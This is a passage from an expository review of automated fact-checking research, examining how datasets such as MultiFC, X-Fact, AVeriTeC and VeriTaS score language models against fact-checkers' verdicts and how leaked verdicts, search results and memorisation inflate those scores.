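| Claim, search snippets and metadata | 41.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 |

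These are macro F1 scores out of 100. The model's score falls by more than half on a new site in a language it was trained on, nearly as much as it falls on a new language. The metadata includes the website's name, so the model can learn how each familiar newsroom tends to rate claims, which doesn't help on other sites. Topics and the mix of labels also differ between sites, so rating habits don't explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, scores on familiar fact-checkers are a poor guide to performance on a new one.

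When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English PolitiFact claims from MultiFC to X-Fact's training data, the best score on familiar sites fell from 41.9 to 38.0, and the score on new sites fell slightly. They suggest that PolitiFact's political claims were too different from X-Fact's more general ones. The result on familiar sites varied a lot between runs, so the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign of a gain.

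### Predicting the verdict without the claim

Adding evidence raised scores on MultiFC, which would normally suggest that the model was checking claims against the evidence. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) tested whether models do this, using 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC. It trained each of three kinds of model on the claim alone, on the Google snippets alone, and on both. A system that reasons from evidence should do best with both, because the snippets alone don't specify which claim to check.

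These are the macro F1 scores for BERT, the strongest of the three:

| Dataset | Claim | Snippets | Claim and snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did considerably better with snippets alone than with both the claim and the snippets. A random forest, a simpler model that used word counts, did slightly better with both inputs, scoring 0.304 compared with 0.299 for snippets alone. But the claim never helped much. Hansen and colleagues also removed snippets one by one and found that BERT with both inputs hardly got worse, so it was making little use of the evidence.

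Snippets can reveal information about the claim, because Google chose them in response to it and they often repeat it. This explains how a model can do well from snippets alone, but not why adding the claim would make BERT worse. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same results, in which case a model that reads only the results must give both claims the same rating.

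The shortcut may be leaked verdicts. Hansen and colleagues excluded results from the site that had rated the claim but not from other fact-checkers, and five fact-checking sites alone supplied about 8% of MultiFC's search results. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) separated leaked snippets from the rest. On Snopes claims, a model that saw only unleaked snippets did worse than one that saw only the claim, but on PolitiFact claims it still did much better. Another possibility is that searches for false claims return a recognisable kind of web page. A follow-up to Hansen's work, also titled *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), concludes that models rely on features typical of fake news in the evidence rather than on whether the evidence supports the claim.

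Hansen and colleagues also trained models on one fact-checker's claims and tested them on the other's, treating PolitiFact's Half True and Snopes's Mixture as the same middle rating. Models trained on PolitiFact recognised between 18% and 33% of PolitiFact's Half True claims, while models trained on Snopes recognised between 0% and 9%. Snopes rated 64% of its claims in this set False and only 12% Mixture, so a model trained on them learns that the middle rating is rare. Ratings that are mapped to the same label may therefore not be interchangeable in training.

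### Verdicts as fine-tuning targets and rewards

Newer work starts from language models already trained on large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* trains such a model further on labelled examples. Sahitaj and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model with 395 million parameters, on PolitiFact verdicts, and compared it with Llama models that received instructions and one example but no fine-tuning. Their search excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and snippets containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk".

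| Model and input | Five classes | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in the labels' proportions | 21.3% | 37.1% | 50.1% |
| ModernBERT, claim | 29.6% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| ModernBERT, claim, context, speaker and search results | 39.2% | 55.9% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, same inputs | 40.5% | 58.9% | 73.4% |

Training on verdicts brought ModernBERT's accuracy within three points of Llama's, although Llama is nearly 180 times its size. Llama's advantage may not reflect better checking, because its training data may include many of the fact-checks. That data runs to December 2023, and the PolitiFact claims run to January 2024. Filtering the search results can't remove what a model learned in training. The experiment didn't test claims from another fact-checker or a later period, so it doesn't show whether what ModernBERT learned would transfer to them.

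*Reinforcement learning* instead uses the verdict to reward the model's answers. The model makes several attempts at each claim, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which could search the web and open pages before answering. They blocked fact-checking sites and anything dated after the claim.

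Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model researched claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps without seeing the verdict. Wang and colleagues kept 4,361 runs that had ended in the stored label and fine-tuned Qwen on them. In the second stage, Qwen made eight attempts at each claim. An attempt earned 1 point for matching the label, up to 0.15 for not wasting searches and 0.05 for correct formatting. The training claims came from AVeriTeC, QuanTemp++ and SciFact. AVeriTeC's annotators derive new labels from evidence, QuanTemp++ contains numerical claims from fact-checkers, and SciFact contains scientific claims that don't come from fact-checkers.

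| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 66.2% | 75.4% |
| SciFact | 69.2% | 89.9% |
| QuanTemp++ | 64.5% | 86.9% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims), unseen | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims), unseen | 43.7% | 47.2% |
| HealthFC (health claims), unseen | 40.4% | 57.3% |

The second stage raised scores by an average of 17 points on the datasets that supplied training claims and 8 points on the others, where most of the gain came from HealthFC. Of these datasets, ClaimPlus comes closest to a test on later claims. Its scores are consistent with a test set of 160 claims, in which case the gain there would be five claims. None of the unseen datasets can show the effect of changing only the fact-checker, because the subjects and label definitions change too.

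When the second stage used standard reinforcement learning, without the search bonus or extra weight for the rarer labels, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.6% on QuanTemp++ but fell from 62.5% to 52.5% on ClaimPlus. Accuracy also rose on AVeriTeC, but macro F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.8. The model was getting better at the common labels in its training data and worse at the others. The full version of the second stage avoided this, although each configuration was trained only once.

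Wrong labels also cause problems in both stages. The first stage discards runs that correctly contradict a mistaken verdict. The second trains only on the 7,483 claims where Qwen disagreed with the label at least once in three tries, including 2,689 where it disagreed all three times. Many of these claims are presumably just hard, but selecting for disagreement with the label also selects claims whose label is wrong.

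Other designs reward more than the final answer. *Veri-R1* (2025) gives separate points for retrieving the right evidence, to guard against lucky guesses, but gives the label extra weight. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) gives a reward after every action and trains the model to maximise the total. These designs could discourage the kind of shortcut that Hansen and colleagues found, but they need correct evidence or judgments of each step, and an archive of verdicts alone contains neither. X-Fact still offers a more direct test of transfer between fact-checkers, and *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025) used it to evaluate newer language models.

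### ClaimReview and the supply of verdicts

Datasets like MultiFC depend on fact-checkers continuing to publish verdicts that a program can find. Since about 2015, many fact-checkers have added *ClaimReview* markup to their articles, a few lines of code that give the claim, who made it and the rating. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) calls ClaimReview probably the largest structured data journalism project ever. With the markup, dataset builders don't have to write a separate scraper for each site. Gupta and Srikumar, for example, found many of X-Fact's articles by querying Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search engine for fact-checks.

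In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop supporting ClaimReview in its search results. Poynter (2025) notes that the programme had highlighted work from PolitiFact and the Washington Post as well as fact-checkers in Spain, Britain and Argentina. The markup is an open standard, and the News Literacy Project's *How to find better search results as AI summaries take over* points out that other search engines and AI developers can still use it. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, still publishes it. But sites now have less reason to add the markup, and if they stop, dataset builders will have to go back to scraping pages one layout at a time.

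The change may also affect systems that use search snippets as evidence. Full Fact's *Google search is vandalising the internet* describes a small survey of the organisation's own fact-checks, in which 10–15% of searches displayed text suggesting the opposite of the fact-check's conclusion. A model that uses only the snippet, as MultiFC's does, would receive the reversed verdict as evidence.

Loss of funding is the larger threat to the supply of verdicts. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users, and Mark Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The cut applied to Meta's US programme, according to the report reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. Google stopped funding Australia's AAP FactCheck and then Full Fact, which had received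 over £1 million from Google or funds it supports in the previous year. Full Fact (2025) says more than a third of its income had been coming from large technology companies.

Existing archives are unaffected, so researchers can keep training models on old verdicts. Testing is more vulnerable, because researchers must test each new generation of models on new verdicts that can't have been in its training data, as they did when they tested GPT-4 on LIAR-New.

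## AVeriTeC: deriving the label again from evidence

MultiFC, X-Fact and the Snopes corpus keep the fact-checker's verdict as the label, or map it to another scale, and attach evidence. If that evidence can't justify the verdict, a model can match the label only by guessing or taking a shortcut. AVeriTeC, a dataset from 2023, also gets its claims from fact-checkers, but annotators collect evidence for each claim and then decide the label again from that evidence.

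### Why false claims are hard to refute

PolitiFact checked a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had a reason to publish a denial before the fact-check, so a search for one would probably have found nothing. PolitiFact instead refuted the premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance that comes from sharks.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych use this example in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. They took 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had rated Mostly False or worse and set aside 25 that text-based systems couldn't handle, such as claims about manipulated images. For the other 75, they worked out from each fact-checking article how the fact-checker had refuted the claim.

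| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Evidence against the reasoning behind the claim | 35 | 47% |
| Tracing the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1% |

For 49 of the 75 claims, fact-checkers attacked the reasoning or the source, which works only if one knows where the claim came from. One claim, about the Biden administration "spying" on bank accounts from 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation existed before the fact-check, so a system could have found it. But it refutes the claim only if the system knows that the speaker was relying on it, and that isn't in the claim's text. For many false claims, then, the evidence is available but the link between it and the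 claim is missing.

A published fact-check supplies that link, and Glockner and colleagues measured how often fact-checks had leaked into MultiFC's evidence. Their program searched for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale phrases, and flagged 11,267 of 16,244 misinformation claims, or 69%. When they read samples by hand, they found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones, which implies that about 77% of the misinformation claims had leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had any refuting evidence that wasn't leaked.

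The leaks greatly increase models' accuracy. BERT, trained on the search snippets alone, was right on 59% of the PolitiFact test claims where the program had flagged a leak and 23% of those where it hadn't. Because the two groups contain different claims, Glockner and colleagues also tested the model on the same claims with leaked and unleaked snippets, which confirmed the effect.

They conclude that evidence in a realistic dataset must be sufficient to justify the verdict and must not date from after the fact-check. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation they surveyed met both conditions. LIAR-PLUS has sufficient evidence, but it comes from the fact-check. The Snopes corpus meets the second condition but has insufficient evidence, and MultiFC meets neither.

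### From a fact-check to a new label

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, set out to meet both conditions. Their dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations that publish in English, found through ClaimReview markup. Africa Check and PolitiFact each supplied about 15%. To reduce the surplus of false claims, the researchers took every claim from 2020 and 2021 that a fact-checker had marked true, plus a random selection of the rest. They hired 25 annotators through the data company Appen, who worked in steps:

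1. One annotator reads the fact-checking article and rewrites the claim so that it stands alone. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. The annotator also records the speaker, the date and the fact-checker's verdict, translated into AVeriTeC's four labels.
2. A second annotator reads the article and breaks its reasoning into questions, then answers each from a web page. The article itself can't serve as evidence, but the pages it links to can. If those don't help, the annotator uses a search bar that leaves out pages Google dates after the claim. The annotator then chooses a label, which may differ from the fact-checker's.
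3. A third annotator sees the claim, its metadata and the question-answer pairs, but not the article or the earlier labels. This annotator chooses a label and writes a justification.
4. If the second and third annotators chose the same label, the claim enters the dataset. If not, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3, and the researchers discard the claim if the labels still differ.

The labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

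Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give an example from Morgan Griffith, a US congressman. The stored claim is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years", dated 2 November 2020. It names the country, so it needs no other context, although "previous years" is vague. The second step produced three questions:

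- What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? They were 7,371 million metric tons.
- When did emissions drop? In 2017 they were 6,472.3 million metric tons.
- Did emissions rise after 2017? Yes, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

A second annotator, who saw only these answers, had to reach the same label as the annotator who wrote them. They settled on conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, but one could also argue for supported. Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, and if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been 9% below the 2007 level. Without the third question, supported would be the obvious choice, and the annotator who asked that question had read the fact-check.

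Deriving labels from evidence still leaves a good deal to judgment. To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second team repeat the question-and-answer step for 100 claims. They report a kappa of 0.619, using a version that assumes random raters would choose all four labels equally often. This means the labels matched on about 71 of the 100 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the labels annotators actually used, was 0.503. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset had needed a second round because the first two labels didn't match.

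Refuted is the most common label, and its share is higher in the test claims that the researchers added later:

| Label | Original dataset (4,568) | Added for 2024 (1,215) | Added for 2025 (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 26.8% | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Refuted | 58.4% | 66.5% | 71.9% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Not enough evidence | 8.3% | 12.1% | 4.2% |

### Credit only with adequate evidence

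When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, it correctly answered "supported" but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. This answer would count as a success under plain accuracy, but under the AVeriTeC score a label earns credit only if the system also retrieved adequate evidence.

The original rule compares the system's question-answer pairs with the annotators' pairs using METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording. An algorithm matches each reference pair with a different one of the system's first ten pairs so that the total METEOR score is as high as possible:

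evidence score = total METEOR score of the matched pairs / number of reference pairs

A claim gets 0 points if its evidence score is below 0.25. Otherwise it gets 1 point for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims. Suppose a system's evidence on Griffith's claim matches the first two reference pairs with METEOR scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and misses the third. The evidence score is (0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.30, so the label counts. With only the first match, the evidence score would be 0.17, and the claim would get 0 points even with the right label.

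This rule penalises systems for finding good evidence that the annotators didn't use. On a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator found the country's rank in Africa and another found its alcohol consumption per person. Both answers are useful, but they share few words. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the two teams' evidence, the average score was 0.22, below the cutoff for systems.

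In 2024, teams competing on AVeriTeC rated samples of each other's evidence by hand. The automatic scores were almost uncorrelated with the ratings for coverage (0.005) and relevance (0.008). In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the reference figures but scored well because its wording was similar to the reference's.

The organisers changed the rule for 2025 (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). A language model now splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks how many the system's evidence supports. A label counts if the system's evidence supports more than half of these facts. The correlation with human ratings rose to 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, which is still modest.

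### Results in 2024, 2025 and since

Of the 21 teams that entered in 2024, TUDA_MAI came first with a score of 63%, using GPT-4o. The organisers' baseline scored 11%. In 2025 the organisers allowed only open-weight models, running on a single GPU for at most a minute per claim on average. CTU AIC won with 33.2%, and the baseline scored 20.2%. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes that team's system, HerO 2, which scored 27.1%.

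The two winning scores aren't comparable, because the claims, the models and the evidence rule all changed. Smaller models probably don't explain the whole drop. When Akhtar and colleagues put GPT-4o into CTU AIC's system, the system's score fell to 26.9%, although they hadn't adapted it to the new model.

Both winners did much better on refuted claims than on the two rare labels:

| Label | TUDA_MAI, 2024 | CTU AIC, 2025 |
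|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64% | 18% |
| Refuted | 73% | 40% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 19% | 6% |
| Not enough evidence | 12% | 10% |

A system loses little by ignoring the two rare labels. The Papelo team prevented its system from using either in 2024 and still came fifth with 48%. But these labels most distinguish AVeriTeC from a true-or-false dataset, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether a system can recognise a misleading or unproven claim.

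Some later work reports plain accuracy, without the evidence condition. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. GPT-4o without evidence got 53.2% right, less than the 61.0% for always answering "refuted". ClaimCheck using OpenAI's o4-mini scored 67.0%, while the systems that came first and second in 2024 scored 72.4% and 75.2%. The model that Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning did about as well. These scores are close to the 71% agreement between two teams of human annotators, so it would be hard to tell whether further gains came from better checking or from learning the annotators' habits.

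### Limiting evidence by date

AVeriTeC's protection against leaks depends on dates, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues call it approximate. Google's estimate of a page's date is sometimes wrong. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which can be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim.

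A larger leak affected the 2024 competition. To spare teams the cost of a search engine, the organisers had supplied about 955 documents per claim. A date-format error let in pages published after the claims, including fact-checks, for some of the 1,215 new claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared scores on the new claims with scores on the 1,000 older ones and concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of teams. But the 12 systems known to have used the supplied documents scored 5 points higher on the new claims on average, while the three that used Google scored about 1 point lower. Three systems are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is what one would expect if the leak helped.

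Even without errors, the supplied documents make the task easier than checking a new claim. The organisers found them with searches that included the annotators' questions and answers, and then added the annotators' own evidence. For a sample of 20 claims, Akhtar and colleagues compared how often different searches found complete evidence:

| Search | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
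| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the searches behind the supplied documents | 19 of 20 |

A claim that no fact-checker has investigated has no annotators' questions. Most competing systems therefore search a collection that already reflects the fact-checker's work.

Qwen3, the most-used model in 2025, may also have been trained on fact-checks of the test claims, since its training data probably runs to March 2025 and the claims date from 2024.

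The limit on evidence can also leave a well-founded verdict without enough support. For about 30% of the original claims, the fact-checkers had interviewed experts or people involved in the story. Those interviews may appear only in the fact-check, which annotators can't cite.

### How far the label departs from the verdict

AVeriTeC's guidelines correct one problem, which is that fact-checkers rate unproven claims as false. Annotators are supposed to label these claims "not enough evidence", whatever the original rating, so Harry Reid's remark about Mitt Romney's taxes would probably get that label. Annotators can still choose "refuted" if a claim is extremely unlikely. "Shakira is Canadian" is an example, because so much information about her exists that a Canadian connection would have come up.

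Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't report how often the final label differs from the fact-checker's verdict, even though the first annotator recorded that verdict. In their agreement test, two teams chose different labels for about 29 of the 100 claims. Whenever the teams disagreed, at least one label must have differed from the fact-checker's, so at least 14% of the labels across both teams did. This figure doesn't separate corrections from mistakes, and it is rough because the test covered only 100 claims.

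Fact-checkers also still influence the labels. They chose the claims, which is why most are refuted even though the researchers took every true one they could find. The second annotator sees the verdict before collecting any evidence, and the guidelines require annotators to follow the fact-checker's interpretation of a claim. If PolitiFact compares a politician's jobs figure with the wrong year, the annotator's questions will probably use that year too.

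The third annotator is unlikely to catch this, since someone who sees only the selected answers can tell whether they justify a label, but not whether other evidence would support a different one. The agreement test has the same limitation, because both teams worked from the fact-checking article. To test whether the label depends on the article, a team would have to research the same claims without it.

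## Language models scored against PolitiFact

In AVeriTeC, annotators work out each label again from evidence. It takes much less work to keep the fact-checker's verdict, ask a chatbot to rate the same claim, and count the matches. The result matters in practice because people already use chatbots to check claims. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

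DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek against PolitiFact's verdicts. All the models rated claims both with and without summaries of PolitiFact's articles in the prompt, and some could also search the web. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are no longer current, but the differences in scores between these conditions still show how a model can match PolitiFact without checking anything.

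### Ratings from the claim alone

DeVerna and colleagues tested the standard models on a random half of each year's claims from their set of 24,611 PolitiFact claims. They used half of that sample for the more expensive models, which either search the web or reason (write out intermediate steps before answering). They compared all the models on the 6,137 claims for which every model returned a valid answer. The standard models scored almost the same on these claims as on their larger sample.

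These are macro F1 scores on PolitiFact's six ratings for ten of the models. For OpenAI, the scores in the search columns come from separate versions of the models built for searching.

| Model | Claim and speaker | With web search | With six summaries | With search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | | 0.38 | |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | | 0.84 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
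| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | | 0.89 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | | 0.90 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | | 0.89 | |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | | 0.91 | |

GPT-4o, given only the claim and speaker, matched PolitiFact's exact rating 27% of the time, while always answering "False" would have matched it 31% of the time. Reasoning helped most models a little. o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, but o3-mini gained only 0.01 and Gemini's reasoning model scored slightly lower than the standard one.

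These scores count near misses and "Not enough information" as errors, so a model with a low score may still be able to tell true claims from false ones. Older results show how much accuracy depends on the rating scale. According to DeVerna and colleagues, Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) found that GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only answers were true and false. On the six-step scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for True claims to 47% for Mostly True ones.

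A weak model may default to one rating. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test, gave 78% of the Mostly False claims the correct rating, but only 17% of its Mostly False ratings were right. It must have given that rating to roughly 70% of all claims.

### What the 0.90 measures

The largest gains came from the summaries, which raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. DeVerna and colleagues prepared and used them as follows:

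1. GPT-3.5 received each PolitiFact article together with its verdict and wrote a one-paragraph summary of the main conclusion and supporting facts.
2. A program added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of the summary, in the form "(PolitiFact verdict: False)".
3. Another program turned each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stored all 24,451 vectors in a database.
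4. For each test claim, the database returned the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to the speaker's name and the claim.
5. The model read those summaries and rated the claim, with instructions to use the most relevant information.

The summary of PolitiFact's article about the claim was among the top three in 96% of cases and among the top six in 98%, so the prompt nearly always contained the correct answer. GPT-4o's score of 0.90 therefore measures how well it recognizes the summary about the claim and copies the rating at its end.

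Copying wasn't trivial for every model. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38 with six summaries. Even GPT-4o Search, which had the best overall score with summaries, correctly rated only 64% of Pants on Fire claims, compared with at least 93% of the claims in every other category. It apparently rated many of the missed claims False. The database also returned the right summary less often for Pants on Fire claims.

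DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning about it. Their experiment can't support the claim about reasoning, because the information given to the models included the label, PolitiFact's verdict. To test reasoning, they would have needed to remove the verdict and preferably the article's conclusion too. When Pelrine and colleagues removed only the verdict on LIAR-New, GPT-4's score fell, even with just two possible answers.

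The setup tests whether a chatbot can recognize that a fact-checker has already dealt with a claim. This is useful because politicians and social media users often repeat themselves, so a lookup tool could answer many real questions. But the tool also has to detect when the archive contains nothing relevant, and the models did this badly. The matching summary was missing for about 3% of claims. Across the tests with summaries, models answered "Not enough information" for about 10% of claims, and these were often not the claims whose summaries were missing.

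### Three ways to match a verdict

A model can match PolitiFact's verdict by checking the claim, by finding the published verdict, or by remembering it from training. A single score combines all three, so separating them requires comparing scores.

| How the model gets the answer | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Finding the verdict | Give the model the same claims with fact-checks available and then blocked. The drop measures how much it relied on them. |
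| Remembering | Turn search off and compare claims from before and after the end of the model's training data. |
| Checking | Use claims newer than the training data, block fact-checks, and allow only evidence that existed when the claim appeared. |

DeVerna and colleagues' test with summaries comes close to the first row, although they added fact-checks instead of blocking them. Their other tests don't isolate any one source of information, because models without search could use memory, general knowledge and how the claim sounded, and those with search could also find PolitiFact's article.

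### Finding the fact-check with a search engine

Web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.76. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's original article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and the mini version did so in 44%. Only about 64% of the answers contained any link, so roughly seven in ten answers with links included the article that supplied the label.

The true share of answers that relied on a published verdict is probably higher, because the count leaves out other PolitiFact articles and other fact-checkers, including FactCheck.org and Snopes, which were also among the most-cited sites. A model can also read a page without linking to it. But a link doesn't prove that the model needed the article to reach its rating. DeVerna and colleagues don't compare scores for answers with and without the link, or run the test with fact-checking sites blocked, so we don't know how much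 of the 0.50 gain would remain without those sites.

Search lowered both Gemini models' scores slightly. Their answers almost never included a link (14 of 6,137 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and none for Flash Thinking), which suggests that the searches returned little or that the models made little use of the results.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the risk of a model finding test answers through search depends mainly on how much the searchable material overlaps with the source of the test questions. Even a specialized search engine can return the answers if the test came from the collection it searches. The overlap is nearly complete when a model checks PolitiFact claims with an ordinary web search.

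Some newer benchmarks block fact-checks from search results. *RW-Post* (2025) discards any result whose address contains a string associated with a fact-checker, such as "fact-check". *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking domains and asks the search engine for pages from before the claim. The date limit matters because blocking fact-checking sites doesn't remove newspaper stories that report the verdict. However, search engines don't enforce date limits reliably. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google and DuckDuckGo on forecasting questions and found that later information got through on both.

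Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much evidence published after a claim helps a model check it when fact-checking sites are excluded. They worked out publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence and had Qwen3-14B, an open model, label 2,513 claims as supported or refuted.

| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Only evidence known to predate the claim | 78.2% |
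| All evidence | 84.4% |

Part of the 6.3-point gap between the last two rows (calculated before rounding) comes from missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found nothing they could date to before the claim, so the model received no evidence in the stricter condition. On the other 46%, the gap was 3.1 points. They treat that as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight, because some pages they excluded for lack of a date may have predated the claims. On QuanTemp++, where nearly all the evidence predates the claims, there was no measurable gap.

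Evidence published after the claim helps somewhat on AVeriTeC, but far less than open search helped GPT-4o on PolitiFact. The datasets and measures differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if most of GPT-4o's gain came from reading fact-checks.

### Remembering the answer

Even with search turned off, a model may remember fact-checks from its training data. PolitiFact's articles are public, and most of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test are years old. The models' scores without summaries were fairly stable from year to year, but this is weak evidence against memorization because nearly all of those years fall before the models' training data ends. That leaves few new claims to compare with the old ones.

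The low scores rule out extensive recall of the exact ratings, since a model that remembered them would have done far better than 0.26. A model may still remember something vaguer, such as that a story turned out to be a hoax. That would help much more on a true-or-false test than on one with six ratings.

To look for this kind of memory, Lu and Setiawan gave 2,554 AVeriTeC claims, without evidence, to Qwen3-14B. They then replaced the people, places, dates and other named things with placeholders and repeated the test.

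| | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Supported claims it recognized | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| Refuted claims it recognized | 84.6% | 93.7% |

With the names hidden, the model answered "false" almost every time, so it got more of the refuted claims right and fewer of the supported ones. Accuracy barely changed because 68% of the claims are refuted.

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to memorized outcomes, but hiding names also removes information that even a human fact-checker would need. The software mislabeled COVID-19 as a person's name, so it changed "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" to a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

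To account for this, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims were made. With names hidden, it labeled 68.6% of the supported claims correctly, up from 39.4%, so they conclude that lost information can't explain Qwen's drop. However, GPT-2-XL was right on only 60.6% of the original claims, which is worse than always answering "refuted", so its results are weak evidence of how a capable model without memory of the claims would perform. Memory probably explains some of Qwen's drop, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

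### Models of 2026 on new claims

A cleaner test uses claims that appeared after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gains new claims every quarter. It has 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations, with 1,000 for each quarter from early 2020 to early 2026. Many of the claims come with images or videos.

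VeriTaS uses its own scale instead of PolitiFact's. Four language models read each fact-checking article and score the claim from −1 to +1 on separate questions, including whether it is true and whether it leaves out important context. PolitiFact combines those two questions in one rating. The claim's overall score is its worst score on any question, averaged over the four models. When people scored 204 of the claims, they put 97.5% in the same category (negative, uncertain or positive) as the models did.

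Only about 0.3% of the verdicts fact-checkers publish are on fully accurate claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite false or misleading claims to agree with the fact-check. Accurate claims make up half of the benchmark, and nearly all of them were made this way, so that half isn't a sample of true things people said. Rothermel and colleagues found that models had no noticeable advantage on the rewritten claims, but they warn that a model trained on them might learn to recognize the style.

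The main measure is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the model's score and the label. Rating a completely true claim completely false gives a squared error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, while answering 0 for "not enough information" gives at most 1. Rothermel and colleagues consider a mean squared error of 0.1 a reasonable standard for fact-checking.

These results cover the 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, which are newer than the training data of every model tested. Accuracy is the share of claims that the model put in the correct category out of three.

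| Model | Error, no search | Error, search | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

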